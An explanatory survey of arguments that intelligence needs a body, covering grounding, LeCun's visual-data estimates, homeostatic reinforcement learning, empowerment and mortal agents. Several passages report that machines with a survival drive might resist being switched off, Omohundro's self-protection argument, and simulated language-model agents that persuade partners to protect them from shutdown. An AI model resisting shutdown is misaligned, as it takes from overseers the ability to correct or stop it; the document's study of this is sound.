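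Harnad's solution works better for concepts such as *horse* than for *inflation* or *justice*, which nobody can point at. George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's theory of metaphor, introduced earlier, would fill this gap. In *Philosophy in the Flesh* (1999), they argue that children learn to connect *more* with *up* by repeatedly seeing the water level rise as someone fills a glass, and later speak of prices rising. People similarly talk about time as movement through space. If abstract thought consists of such mappings, a system with no bodily experience has nothing to base them on.

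But people write these metaphors down, so a network trained on text can learn that rising prices may level off, hit a ceiling or fall back. It can acquire much of the mapping without having watched anyone pour water. Lakoff and Johnson could reply that the network has learned the concept's structure but lacks the experience that gives it meaning. However, economists reason about prices using that structure, and it is not obvious that they need to picture anything going up.

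The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou gave a different account in *Perceptual Symbol Systems* (1999). Many theories hold that the mind converts what people perceive into arbitrary symbols, which resemble their objects no more than the word "chair" resembles a chair. Barsalou objected that these theories don't explain how the conversion happens. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) calls this the transduction problem and presents it alongside Harnad's. In Barsalou's view, thinking of a chair consists partly of re-enacting the brain activity involved in seeing chairs and sitting on them, and the mind never converts perceptions into arbitrary symbols.

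Barsalou extends this to abstract concepts. In his example, someone hears that there is a balloon above a cloud, imagines the scene, then looks up and finds that what they see matches. After many such experiences, they have a concept of truth. The example relies on perception and on noticing one's own thoughts, and hardly at all on movement. A program that compares captions with photographs goes through some of the same steps, so his theory supports giving a machine senses of its own more directly than it supports giving it a body that acts.

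Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, draws on much of this work but reaches more cautious conclusions than many advocates. He thinks the evidence shows that bodily experience helps form human concepts. Infants handle objects before they can talk, so their first words refer to things they already know through action. Robots that run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements, learn in roughly the opposite order. Most of their concepts come from text and pictures on the web, and engineers add experience of movement afterwards. Bakshi calls this a developmental inversion.

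Yet he also writes that the strong claim, that a system without a body cannot achieve general intelligence, "goes beyond the available evidence". He defends the more moderate view that bodily experience provides mental structures that training on language alone cannot. This view is reasonable, but it fits awkwardly with the rest of his paper. He includes embodiment among 23 constraints on general intelligence, and his rule is to include only properties whose absence would stop a system from being generally intelligent in some significant range of tasks. To meet that rule, he would have to show that general intelligence needs the structures language can't provide, and that no other kind of training could provide them.

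### Grounding at second hand

Text conveys what people have sensed, as with Tan and Jaiswal's ripe banana, though *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still describes it as ungrounded, like any other set of symbols. People warn each other about hot stoves because stoves burn them, and if stoves were cold, the sentences about them would be different. A network that learns the pattern of those sentences is indirectly connected to stoves. People often rely on indirect connections too. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but he could still talk about elms because other English speakers know which trees they are.

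Mollo and Millière develop this reply in detail. Language models compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers, rather than the symbols Harnad had in mind, but the question of what connects the vectors to the world remains. Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that people call grounding, two of which are easy to confuse. Sensorimotor grounding is a connection to perception and movement, while an internal state has referential grounding when it is about something in the world. They argue that Harnad's problem is about reference, and that a system can have referential grounding without sensorimotor grounding.

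Mollo and Millière's argument uses a theory of how internal states come to be about things. A state in a frog's brain is about flies if it responds to flies and if the frog has it because responding to flies helped earlier frogs eat. The state needs both a connection to flies and a history that makes tracking them its function. Learning to predict text supplies the connection, but it rewards a model for matching what people write, whether or not that is true. Mollo and Millière think further training on human ratings can supply the history, because people prefer answers that get the world right. They conclude that a system needs neither images nor a body for its states to refer to things, and that having either would not be enough. Bakshi agrees about bodies but thinks language models still lack grounding.

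Training on human ratings may not connect a model's states to the world. Raters often can't check an answer, so training may reward whatever sounds right, and the states would then have the function of tracking people's opinions. This is less worrying where raters can test the answer, for instance by following a recipe.

The reply also leaves open how much a model can know about the things it refers to. Relying on other people let Putnam talk about elms, but it would not have helped him find one in a wood. Writers leave out what every reader already knows, such as how hard to grip a wet glass, and tests of actual models are needed to show how much of this a model can recover from text. A system with no access to the world also cannot find out anything that nobody has reported. If nobody sensed the world, text would stop containing new information about it. Second-hand grounding therefore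 supports the first step of the ladder, the claim that intelligence needs information that once came from sensing.

### How much a four-year-old sees

Even if text can be about the world, it may contain too little of it. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, compared the text that trains a language model with what a child sees by the age of four. He was then chief AI scientist at Meta, and he gave the figures in a lecture at Harvard. His calculation goes as follows, with bytes converted to terabytes (a terabyte is a trillion bytes) and a token meaning a word or part of a word:

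- **Text:** 10 trillion tokens × 2 bytes each = 20 terabytes
- **Time awake:** 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds = 57.6 million seconds
- **Optic nerves:** 2 million fibres × 10 bytes per second = 20 megabytes per second
- **Vision:** 57.6 million seconds × 20 megabytes = 1,152 terabytes
- **Ratio:** 1,152 ÷ 20 = about 58

LeCun rounded the ratio to 50. He added that a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to finish the text, while a child takes in the same number of bytes in under 300 hours. Both figures follow from his assumptions.

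By 2026, LeCun was giving a different result. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he told a conference in Paris that the text on the internet and a four-year-old's visual experience each come to about 100 terabytes. Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, reports that LeCun's estimate for the child now assumes each nerve fibre carries one byte per second instead of ten. His estimate of the amount of text also grew fivefold. He now puts the time needed to read it at 400,000 years. If he kept the same reading speed, the increase in text comes about equally from counting more words and from counting more bytes per word.

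The table shows how each assumption changes the ratio. The longer waking time comes from *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022), which estimates a five-year-old's total time awake at about 99 million seconds. Scaled down to four years, that is roughly 21,500 hours.

| Assumption changed | Child's vision (terabytes) | Text (terabytes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (LeCun's 2024 figures) | 1,152 | 20 | 58 |
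| 21,500 hours awake | 1,550 | 20 | 78 |
| 100 terabytes of text | 1,152 | 100 | 12 |
| One byte per fibre per second | 115 | 20 | 6 |
| One byte per fibre and 100 terabytes of text | 115 | 100 | about 1 |

The rate assumed for each nerve fibre matters most, and the lower one is probably nearer the truth. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (2006), Kristin Koch and colleagues recorded signals from guinea pig retinas and estimated that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. With a million fibres, each carries a little more than one byte a second. So a child's advantage in raw data over a text-only model, which looked enormous in 2024, may not exist. Many current models have also trained on pictures and video, which all these versions leave out.

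Language models are trained on far more words than a child hears. Frank (2023) estimates that a child is likely to hear at most about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) describes a competition to train models on amounts of language closer to a child's, and estimates that ordinary models are trained on 100,000 to a million times more words than a person learns from. LeCun might say that children can learn from so few words because they have seen so much, which is plausible, but the competition gave the idea little support. One track let teams train on images paired with text, and no entry beat the organizers' baseline models.

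### What the bytes are worth

Equal numbers of bytes need not contain equal amounts of useful information. The podcast host Lex Fridman raised this point with LeCun in 2024, suggesting that language is already highly compressed because people work out what matters before they write it down (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). LeCun answered that language is too approximate and that most human knowledge comes from interacting with the physical world. He also said that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, but that this reality could be simulated.

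Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister's *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) suggests how small the useful part could be. It estimates that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in something like a billion. A fast typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or around ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. The estimates are similar for activities as different as solving a Rubik's cube and playing video games.

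At 10 bits per second, a child's first four years come to 72 megabytes. LeCun's 20 terabytes of text is about 280,000 times as much. That comparison is unfair to the child because the text could be compressed too, but even at one bit per character it would be about 70,000 times larger. The 72 megabytes is also a poor measure of what a child learns. Zheng and Meister measured how fast people make choices and act on them, and the brain may use far more data than that to learn to see. Still, raw byte counts can settle little, because the two ways of counting the same four years differ by a factor of 16 million.

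Much of the difference comes from repetition. A child who stares at a wall for ten minutes receives 12 gigabytes at LeCun's original rate and learns almost nothing from them. Video files are small enough to send over the internet largely because successive frames are nearly the same, so the software can store one frame in full and then only the changes. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* also adjusts for repetition when estimating how many images a child has seen. By the age of five, a child has fixed its eyes on something about 254 million times, but the estimate counts only one new image for every 3 to 24 of these fixations. That leaves 11 to 85 million images, far fewer than the 940 million used to train one of the image-recognition networks in the study.

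LeCun accepts that video is repetitive but thinks a learner can use the repetition. One frame resembles the next because objects keep their shape, persist when hidden and fall when dropped, so a network that learns to predict what comes next has to pick up some of these regularities. It can't predict everything, though, and in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun argues that a good learner has to discard whatever it can't predict, much as the gas laws leave out the movements of individual molecules. This is a better argument than the comparison of bytes, and it partly undermines that comparison, because the byte total includes all the detail a good learner would discard.

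If a lack of visual data held back intelligence in general, language models should be weak in every area. In his 2024 lecture, LeCun listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among their weaknesses. Their mathematics has improved enormously since then, probably not because they were trained on more images. In 2026 he was still pointing out that nobody had built a fully self-driving car or a household robot. He would count these as failures of intelligence because the advanced machine intelligence he wants to build is the kind found in animals, which he thinks includes an understanding of the physical world. If intelligence is defined only by work done on a computer, these failures are much weaker evidence that it depends on visual data.

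### More senses rather than more data

The claim that understanding needs several kinds of sensory input is easier to defend than the claim that it needs a large amount. A stick half in water looks bent, but running a hand along it shows that it is straight. Suppose that sight and touch are each wrong about one object in ten, for unrelated reasons. Both will be wrong about only one object in a hundred, so when they agree, the learner has good reason to trust them. Adding a second camera beside the first would double the amount of data but help much less, because whatever causes an error in one camera will usually cause the same error in the other.

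People do take advantage of this when they combine their senses. Marc Ernst and Martin Banks (2002) asked volunteers to judge the height of a ridge that they could both see and feel. As the experimenters made the picture noisier, the volunteers relied more on touch, and their judgements were close to the best possible from combining the two sources. The experiment tested only how people perceive a ridge, so it doesn't show whether this kind of cross-checking improves reasoning in general.

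Text also offers independent checks. A weather station's records and a farmer's diary may agree about a frost although neither writer knew of the other. But a thousand web pages that copied the same mistake look like a thousand independent sources, and a system that has only the pages cannot check them by observing the world. A camera or a thermometer would help, and neither needs a body that can move. A comment on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points to blind and deafblind people, which suggests that the number of senses can't be decisive either.

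Variety can also come from a single sense if the viewpoint moves. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) considers newborn animals raised with only one object to look at. As they move around, they see many different images of it, from various distances and angles. Neural networks trained on such images also learned a general representation of the object's shape, although they controlled none of the movement.

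Recordings leave out the choice of what to look at next. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) used video from cameras worn by young children, about a week of visual experience spread over two years, and listed this lack of control as one of the study's limits. LeCun illustrates what control might add with babies of about eight months, who throw toy after toy from a high chair to see whether it falls and are fascinated by a helium balloon because it doesn't. A network could learn from a recording of the toys, but it couldn't choose to try the balloon. Making that choice already involves a sensorimotor loop, which the case for rich sensory experience doesn't require.

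## The case that a mind needs a body it must keep alive

The fifth step of the ladder is the claim that intelligence needs a body that must maintain itself. Many of its defenders think only such a body gives a mind reasons of its own. A baby who throws toys from a high chair, for example, wants to see what will happen. A machine with an arm could throw toys too, but its reason would normally come from an engineer.

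Some philosophers and biologists argue that nothing can matter to a system unless it has to work to keep existing. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio thinks that an intelligent creature gets its goals from feelings, which reflect how well its body is doing. More recently, Damasio and others have argued that an agent learns lessons that are useful more widely if it can be damaged or die. Experiments can test whether vulnerable agents learn better, but it is much harder to test whether anything matters to them.

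### What matters to a bacterium

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that living things are distinguished by autopoiesis, or self-production. Unlike a car factory, which makes something other than itself, a cell makes its own parts. It takes in nutrients and turns them into proteins and fats, some of which form the membrane around it. The membrane keeps the cell's chemicals from drifting apart, so they can continue the reactions that produce the membrane.

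The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) that things can be good or bad for an organism because it has to keep replacing its material and dies if it stops. A stone, by contrast, continues to exist without doing anything. Evan Thompson, in *Mind in Life* (2007), gives the example of bacteria swimming towards sugar. The sugar is food because the bacteria need it to stay alive, not because of anything in its chemistry.

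Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that self-production isn't enough for a cell to distinguish a small risk from a serious one. The cell must also respond when it drifts towards the limits of what it can survive, rather than simply carry on until conditions kill it. Di Paolo and other enactivists, who think of cognition as something an organism does in its dealings with the world, describe living systems as precarious, meaning that the processes that make up an organism depend on one another and run down if that mutual support fails.

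*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) applies these ideas to AI. Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get as much reward as possible. Rafiee and Sutton ask whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour, and whether the standard it uses is its own. A network that learns to label photographs meets neither condition, because people supply the correct labels and the network can't check its answers without them. A reinforcement learner does evaluate its behaviour, including delayed effects, but a programmer decides what earns a reward.

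Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) think most robots also lack a body they must keep alive. In *Glamour muscles*, they point out that a phone can beep more urgently as its battery runs down, but a flat battery does it no harm, and it works perfectly again once someone plugs it in. Being fragile isn't enough to make something embodied, since a soufflé can collapse. They count a machine as embodied if it acts to prevent its own disintegration and can change what it senses and does in ways its designers didn't specify.

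One of Beaulieu and Kriegman's examples is the cyberneticist Gordon Pask, who grew metal circuits in a chemical solution. He supplied energy for growth only where a circuit's output responded to sound, and the circuits developed a sensitivity to vibration that nobody had designed. Beaulieu and Kriegman conclude that a program that can't move through space could be more embodied than a walking, talking robot. On their view, a system could skip the fourth step of the ladder and still reach the fifth.

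This is a constitutive argument, on which having something at stake is part of having a mind. But a system with nothing at stake might still learn a wide range of tasks. To show that general intelligence requires precariousness, defenders of the argument would need to identify tasks that a system fails because nothing matters to it.

The best candidate argument is Dreyfus's, repeated by Rafiee and Sutton, that a learner's needs determine which similarities are worth noticing. But goals can also determine this, wherever they come from. Route-planning software leaves out the colour of the houses because colour doesn't affect the length of the journey, even though the software has no need to arrive.

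The objection that a machine's goals come from outside may seem unfair, since people didn't choose to need water either. Enactivists can reply that a person's need for water is inseparable from how the body works, whereas a programmer can replace a program's reward function and the program will run just as well. This difference may determine whether a goal is the system's own, but it doesn't show that a system with goals set by someone else would perform worse.

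*What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* claims that the autonomy and general capability people want from AGI would require recreating an organism's dependence on its environment. It adds that this may be impossible, or may produce something nobody can control. The claim is plausible for autonomy, but general capability is a separate issue, since an employee who learns any job the company assigns has it without choosing the jobs.

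### Feelings as a source of goals

Damasio's argument is about motivation. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) observe that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They think an intelligent agent should have self-preservation as a meta-goal, from which it can work out other goals. For instance, a robot that had to stay cool would have a reason to look for shade and learn where it falls in the afternoon.

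Man and Damasio say that in living creatures with minds, feelings express how well the body is keeping itself alive. They think today's robots have no use for feelings because people keep them in working order, as Science News explained in *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*. They propose building robots out of soft materials full of sensors, so that a cut in the skin would register as a threat and prompt a repair. They expect such a robot to find its own solutions to unfamiliar dangers, whereas an ordinary robot would need a programmed response to each one.

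Man and Damasio also believe that advanced thought grew out of the brain's older job of regulating the body. They may be right about evolution, but that doesn't mean thought can only arise that way. The same objection applies to Brooks's argument that seeing and moving came first. Staying alive is also different from being generally intelligent. People prove theorems, cook for others and sometimes risk their lives climbing mountains. A robot's need for electricity gives it a reason to find a socket, but not to do any of these things.

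Man and Damasio could answer that curiosity and ambition developed from bodily drives. Even so, a learner may need curiosity rather than the drives that produced it, and engineers can reward a program directly for exploring. It is also unclear whether the machine would have to feel anything. A battery gauge can make a robot drop other tasks and head for the charger, which is part of what hunger does for an animal. People with reduced feedback from their bodies provide separate evidence about how much thinking depends on such signals.

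### Reward as a return to balance

The idea that bodily needs supply goals has a precise mathematical form, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin developed to explain animal behaviour. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) treat the state of the body as a list of quantities, such as temperature and blood sugar. Each quantity has a set point, its ideal value. The animal's drive is the distance between its present state and the set points:

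D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the present level of one quantity and hᵢ* is its set point. The numbers m and n control the shape of the function, and setting both to 2 gives ordinary straight-line distance. An event is rewarding to the extent that it reduces the drive:

reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose an animal's set points are 10 units each of energy and water, and it has 7 units of energy and 6 of water. It is 3 units short of energy and 4 short of water, so its drive is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The table shows how much different events would be worth to the animal from that starting point.

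| Event | Energy | Water | New drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eats 3 units of food | 10 | 6 | 4 | +1 |
| Drinks 4 units of water | 7 | 10 | 3 | +2 |
| Eats 6 units of food | 13 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Uses up 1 unit of each | 6 | 5 | about 6.4 | about −1.4 |

The value of a meal depends on the state of the body. Three units of food are worth 1 to this thirsty animal, but they would be worth 3 if it had plenty of water. Keramati and Gutkin's model also explains why animals act before their bodies are out of balance. In one experiment, animals received a signal before each daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent that learned from the model's reward rule acquired the same response.

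Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that maximizes these rewards also minimizes its deviations from the set points over time, provided it gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones. If it weighted all rewards equally, its total reward would depend only on its starting and final states, so an animal that nearly starved and then ate would do as well as one that never went hungry.

The proof shows how an ordinary learning method can produce the behaviour of something that looks after itself. But it also makes a homeostatic agent look less special, because the agent is a reinforcement learner with a particular reward function, and the programmer still chooses the set points. The regulated quantities don't have to be bodily. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) mentions a proposal that people's financial targets work as set points in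 the same way.

Later versions are more lifelike. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning*, Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) simulated an agent that needed two resources, each with its own target level. Its reserves changed even when it did nothing, and it became tired if it walked too far or went too long without sleep. It learned to keep itself in balance, which suggests that the method can cope with a body that needs constant upkeep.

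### Keeping options open

A homeostatic agent with modest needs might stay beside its food. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio, 2025) explains why a vulnerable agent might become more intelligent than that. The paper defines its terms for any agent that has sensors, actuators (parts that act, such as motors) and a policy (a rule for choosing what to do). The delivery robot in the table is an added illustration.

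| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Conditions in the world can directly change the agent's sensors, actuators or policy | Rain fogs the robot's camera |
| Terminal state | A state that no action can get the agent out of | The robot lies at the bottom of a canal |
| Integrity | The agent's ability, in its present condition, to avoid terminal states | The robot can still see well enough to stay on the path |
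| Vulnerability | The extent to which changes to the agent's sensors, actuators or policy make a terminal state more likely | With a fogged camera, the robot is more likely to fall in |
| Empowerment | How much influence the agent's actions have over future states | On an open path, the robot can reach many places |

An agent is mortal in Christov-Moore's sense if it can reach a terminal state that no outside reset will undo. Most simulated agents are not mortal in this sense, because the program restarts them whenever they fail. Mortal computation is a different idea, in which learned knowledge is inseparable from one piece of hardware.

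Christov-Moore and colleagues define empowerment in words, but it also has a formula, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) gives it as:

empowerment(e) = max over p(A) of I(A; S′ | e)

In this formula, e is the present state of the world, A is the agent's action and S′ is what its sensors register afterwards. I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much the action reveals about the later reading. The maximum is over p(A), the probabilities with which the agent could choose each action. When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart.

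For example, a robot in the middle of a room can move north, south, east or west and end up in four different places, so its empowerment over one step is 2 bits. In a dead end, three of those moves leave it where it is, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If its motors fail, every action has the same result and its empowerment is zero, as *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) notes. It is also zero if the motors work but the sensors don't, because the robot can't detect any difference between the results. Empowerment measures what an agent could do, whether or not it does it.

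Christov-Moore and colleagues then argue that a mortal agent has to avoid terminal states, where empowerment is zero. Because it can't foresee every danger, its most reliable way to avoid terminal states over a long period is to keep many options open. To do that in a changing world, they argue, the agent needs to know what its actions cause, not just which action worked last time. Knowledge of causes carries over to new situations. For example, a robot that understands doors and stairs can find its way out of an unfamiliar building, where a memorized route from another building wouldn't help.

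They add that sensitivity has benefits as well as drawbacks. An agent whose body and way of learning can change may adapt to conditions its designers never considered, though it can also change for the worse. Stress could signal when a large change is worthwhile. In animals, severe or lasting stress can make the brain more ready to revise what it has learned.

This is the most useful argument for the fifth step because it predicts better performance. Its weak point is the inference from mortality to causal knowledge. Bacteria, barnacles and oak trees are mortal, but they survive through fixed responses, hard shells or huge numbers of offspring. Mortality may favor causal knowledge in creatures that can already acquire it, but it doesn't create that ability.

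A designer can also reward an agent for keeping its options open without making it mortal. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player who pushes a box into a corner can never get it out, so a program has to learn to avoid irreversible mistakes even though nothing in the game can harm it. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite simulated agents whose designers rewarded them for the variety of their possible futures. The agents went straight to food when their energy was low and wandered about when it wasn't. Their self-preservation came from a preference for keeping options open, which is the reverse of what the argument requires.

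Christov-Moore and colleagues also cite a study in which agents that switched between behaviours based on their internal bodily states did better than agents that switched based on everything they could observe. The advantage grew in complex environments. This supports giving an agent information about its own needs, but a simulated body was enough to provide it.

### A classifier that changes its own learning rate

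In *Need is All You Need* (2022), Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven of Google directly tested whether vulnerability helps a learner. They used a small neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. They made the digits affect the network's learning rate, which controls how much it adjusts itself after each example. Digits from 0 to 4 lowered the rate and digits from 5 to 9 raised it.

The network could accept or refuse these effects. At regular intervals, such as every hundred images, it went through the following steps:

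1. It classified the digit in front of it, and so predicted whether the digit would raise or lower its learning rate.
2. It simulated training itself on recent images at the changed rate, and again at its present rate.
3. It adopted the changed rate if that version of itself classified the recent images more accurately.

A rate that started at 0.005 would go up or down by 0.0005 at a time. Man and colleagues compare the arrangement to someone who has to tell coffee from beer while drinking one or the other to stay alert. A bad choice could make the network learn worse and so lead to more bad choices.

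To make the environment unstable, they swapped the labels of two randomly chosen digits. If 0 and 9 were swapped, for example, the correct answer became "nine" for every picture of a 0 and "zero" for every picture of a 9. They varied the number of swaps per epoch (one pass through the training images). They compared the vulnerable network with one whose learning rate stayed constant and one whose rate changed at random. They ran each version 20 times and repeated the experiment with pictures of clothing.

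With no swaps, the constant network was the most accurate. The vulnerable network was only slightly worse with up to about ten swaps per epoch. At 500 swaps, or one for every hundred images, the constant network's accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, while the vulnerable network kept improving. The network with the random rate gave very uneven results. When periods with few or no swaps alternated with periods of frequent swaps, the vulnerable network had the best average accuracy, though it raised its learning rate when swaps were frequent and was slow to lower it afterwards.

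Man and colleagues attribute the advantage to having "skin in the game", but there is a simpler explanation. When labels change constantly, a network needs a high learning rate to replace what it has learned before they change again. Only the vulnerable network could raise its rate when that helped. Giving the other network a higher constant rate might have narrowed the gap. Man and colleagues say they did not compare their network with standard methods that adjust the size of learning steps automatically, such as Adam. They suspect methods relying on accumulated past adjustments would be unsuitable when the labels keep changing. That prediction is reasonable but needs testing.

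The published pseudocode raises a further doubt about how vulnerable the network was. If the network mistakes a 3 for an 8 and accepts the digit, the program raises the learning rate, as it would for a real 8. The fact that the digit was a 3 has no effect. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, a misreading affected which change the network got to consider, but didn't trick it into accepting a harmful one.

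A better control would let a network simulate both a higher and a lower rate at each interval, unaffected by any digits. This network would probably do at least as well, because it wouldn't have to wait for a high digit before raising its rate. If so, the benefit came from the network's ability to monitor and adjust its own learning, not from its vulnerability.

### Later experiments with mortal agents

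Naoto Yoshida, Yasuo Kuniyoshi and others have since used homeostatic rewards with larger networks. According to Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin's review, simulated agents had to reach food to keep their internal states in balance, and learned to move their whole bodies as a by-product. Some of the agents learned from camera images, and the method has also worked on a real robot. The review describes another study in which an agent adapted better to complex surroundings if it had a separate learner for each need. These results show that bodily needs can organize behaviour, but not that an agent with needs learns more general skills than an equally capable agent with some other reward.

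Horibe and Yoshida (2024) make a more ambitious proposal in *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, which is to combine homeostatic rewards with a network that has a memory and trains on many related tasks. Such networks can learn to behave as if they contained a model of their environment, although nobody builds one in. Horibe and Yoshida hypothesize that curiosity and a model of the world could both emerge from the single goal of staying alive, but they report no experimental results. The earlier networks they build on learned from ordinary rewards, so even a successful test would leave it unclear whether mortality had helped.

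One set of experiments does test what vulnerability produces without extra help from the designer. Christov-Moore and colleagues expect vulnerable agents to learn to look after one another, because a healthy partner gives each agent more options. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) simulated pairs of agents that needed food. In the simplest version, one agent could either eat or pass food to a partner that had no other supply. If either went hungry for ten steps in a row, the run ended for both.

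An agent that cared only about its own energy rarely shared. Letting it see how hungry its partner was made no difference. It shared only when Yoshida and Man changed its drive to include half of its partner's:

drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

The result was the same in a version where both agents could move around and find food. Either might have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it, so each had a selfish reason to keep its partner alive. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite these experiments in support of their account, but shared danger alone did not lead the agents to help each other. They helped because of a term that the designers added. The agents were simple and did not maximize empowerment, so a more capable agent might still learn to help without such a term.

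Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that a machine with a drive to survive might resist being switched off, but they think a powerful machine with no stake in the world could be more dangerous. Man and Damasio propose giving robots empathy to address the same worry. If Yoshida and Man's results hold more widely, engineers would have to build that empathy in.

### Whether survival is special

Keramati and Gutkin's proof supports the objection that survival may be just one difficult goal among many. If staying alive can be written as a reward function, another difficult goal might teach an agent as much. The AI researchers Ma and Narayanan, who argue that intelligence doesn't need a body, raise a similar objection.

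Survival is unusual in that it has no natural end, it brings many different needs into conflict, and failure is permanent. An agent that must find food, avoid predators and sleep needs more than one narrow skill. But running a company also has no natural end and involves competing demands, and bankruptcy can be hard to reverse. If these features explain why survival makes creatures intelligent, a designer could build them into other tasks.

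Self-preservation can also follow from other goals. In a 2008 paper that Man and Damasio cite, Steve Omohundro argued that a system pursuing almost any goal will tend to protect itself, since it can't achieve the goal if someone switches it off. A robot that has to deliver parcels for ten years has a reason to avoid falling into canals even if it has no fear of death. It would need to foresee the danger, as would a robot that wanted to live.

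A second objection is that an agent could have stakes in a simulation. Christov-Moore and colleagues seem to accept this, despite the word "physical" in their title. They suggest simulated worlds in which sensors wear out, motors weaken and thinking uses up energy. In *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, Chen and Chen (2026) count a simulated agent as precarious if its condition can deteriorate or fail, its own actions affect whether that happens, and the danger influences what it does later. In one system that meets their standard, four language-model agents lose power every turn. They can negotiate for more, but an agent that reaches zero shuts down permanently.

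Chen and Chen built an agent that learns how to talk to a partner so that the partner will protect it. They compared a body that carried its damage forward with one that they reset. The agent's words changed how the partner behaved in both cases, but they affected the agent's future only when the damage carried forward. This shows that researchers can use a simulation to distinguish an agent with something to lose from one without, but not that the agent with something to lose is better at solving other problems.

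Defenders of the constitutive argument can say that simulated agents aren't really precarious, because the computer would run just as well if they all died, and a programmer could bring them back from a saved copy. But if simulated agents learned everything that living ones do, they would be just as capable, and would differ only in whether they were alive or had a point of view. Those who think vulnerability improves learning have no reason to reject simulations, as long as the agent can't count on a reset.

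### Life, consciousness and breakdowns

In *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1999), the philosopher Margaret Boden asked whether a computer program or a robot could be alive. She distinguished three senses of metabolism: needing energy, storing and budgeting it, and using it to build and maintain one's own body. Any computer needs energy, and a robot with a battery can budget it, but Boden thought that life requires metabolism in the third sense. If she is right, a simulated creature isn't alive. It would take a separate argument to show that only living things can be intelligent, so Boden's view of life doesn't make her a supporter of the fifth step.

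In *Being You* (2021), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that conscious experience is rooted in the way the brain predicts and regulates the state of a living body. He also warns against assuming that machines will become conscious once they are intelligent enough, because he thinks intelligence and consciousness can exist separately. His theory therefore gives no reason to expect an unconscious machine to be bad at learning. Damasio's position is harder to classify, since he wants feelings to improve a machine's performance as well as to shed light on consciousness.

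Even if some kind of vulnerability helps, a vulnerable machine would not necessarily need frequent repairs. In *Need is All You Need*, only the network's learning rate was at stake, and a simulated body can wear out without anyone having to replace a part. A truly autopoietic machine would have to do far more, including its own repairs, so its owner might have less to do.

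## The case that intelligence needs no body

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing suggested building a machine with a simple, childlike mind and then educating it. The machine would have no legs, so its teacher could not ask it to go out and fill the coal scuttle, and it might have no eyes. Turing didn't think this mattered much, and cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as proof that education can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. He expected the teacher to use rewards and punishments, but a reward was only a signal that made the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done. The machine therefore needed no feelings, unlike the robots that Damasio wants to build. Most of the teaching would use language, because rewards alone convey little information.

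The same paper introduced the imitation game, now known as the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing liked that typing separated intellectual abilities from physical ones. He did not want to penalize a machine for doing badly in a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, suspect that this separation owes a lot to culture. They argue that schools' preference for written tests has shaped how researchers pursue AI. By the 17th century, they say, Leibniz's writings on calculus counted as science but his mine pumps did not. They also argue that embodiment, invention, complex inference and self-awareness combined with language to produce symphonies and scientific theories. They may be right about how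 humans came to produce such things, but a machine might be able to do it another way.

Turing didn't rule out a body either. At the end of his paper he recommended trying two ways to begin. One was to start with an abstract activity such as chess. The other was to buy the machine the best sense organs available and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them.

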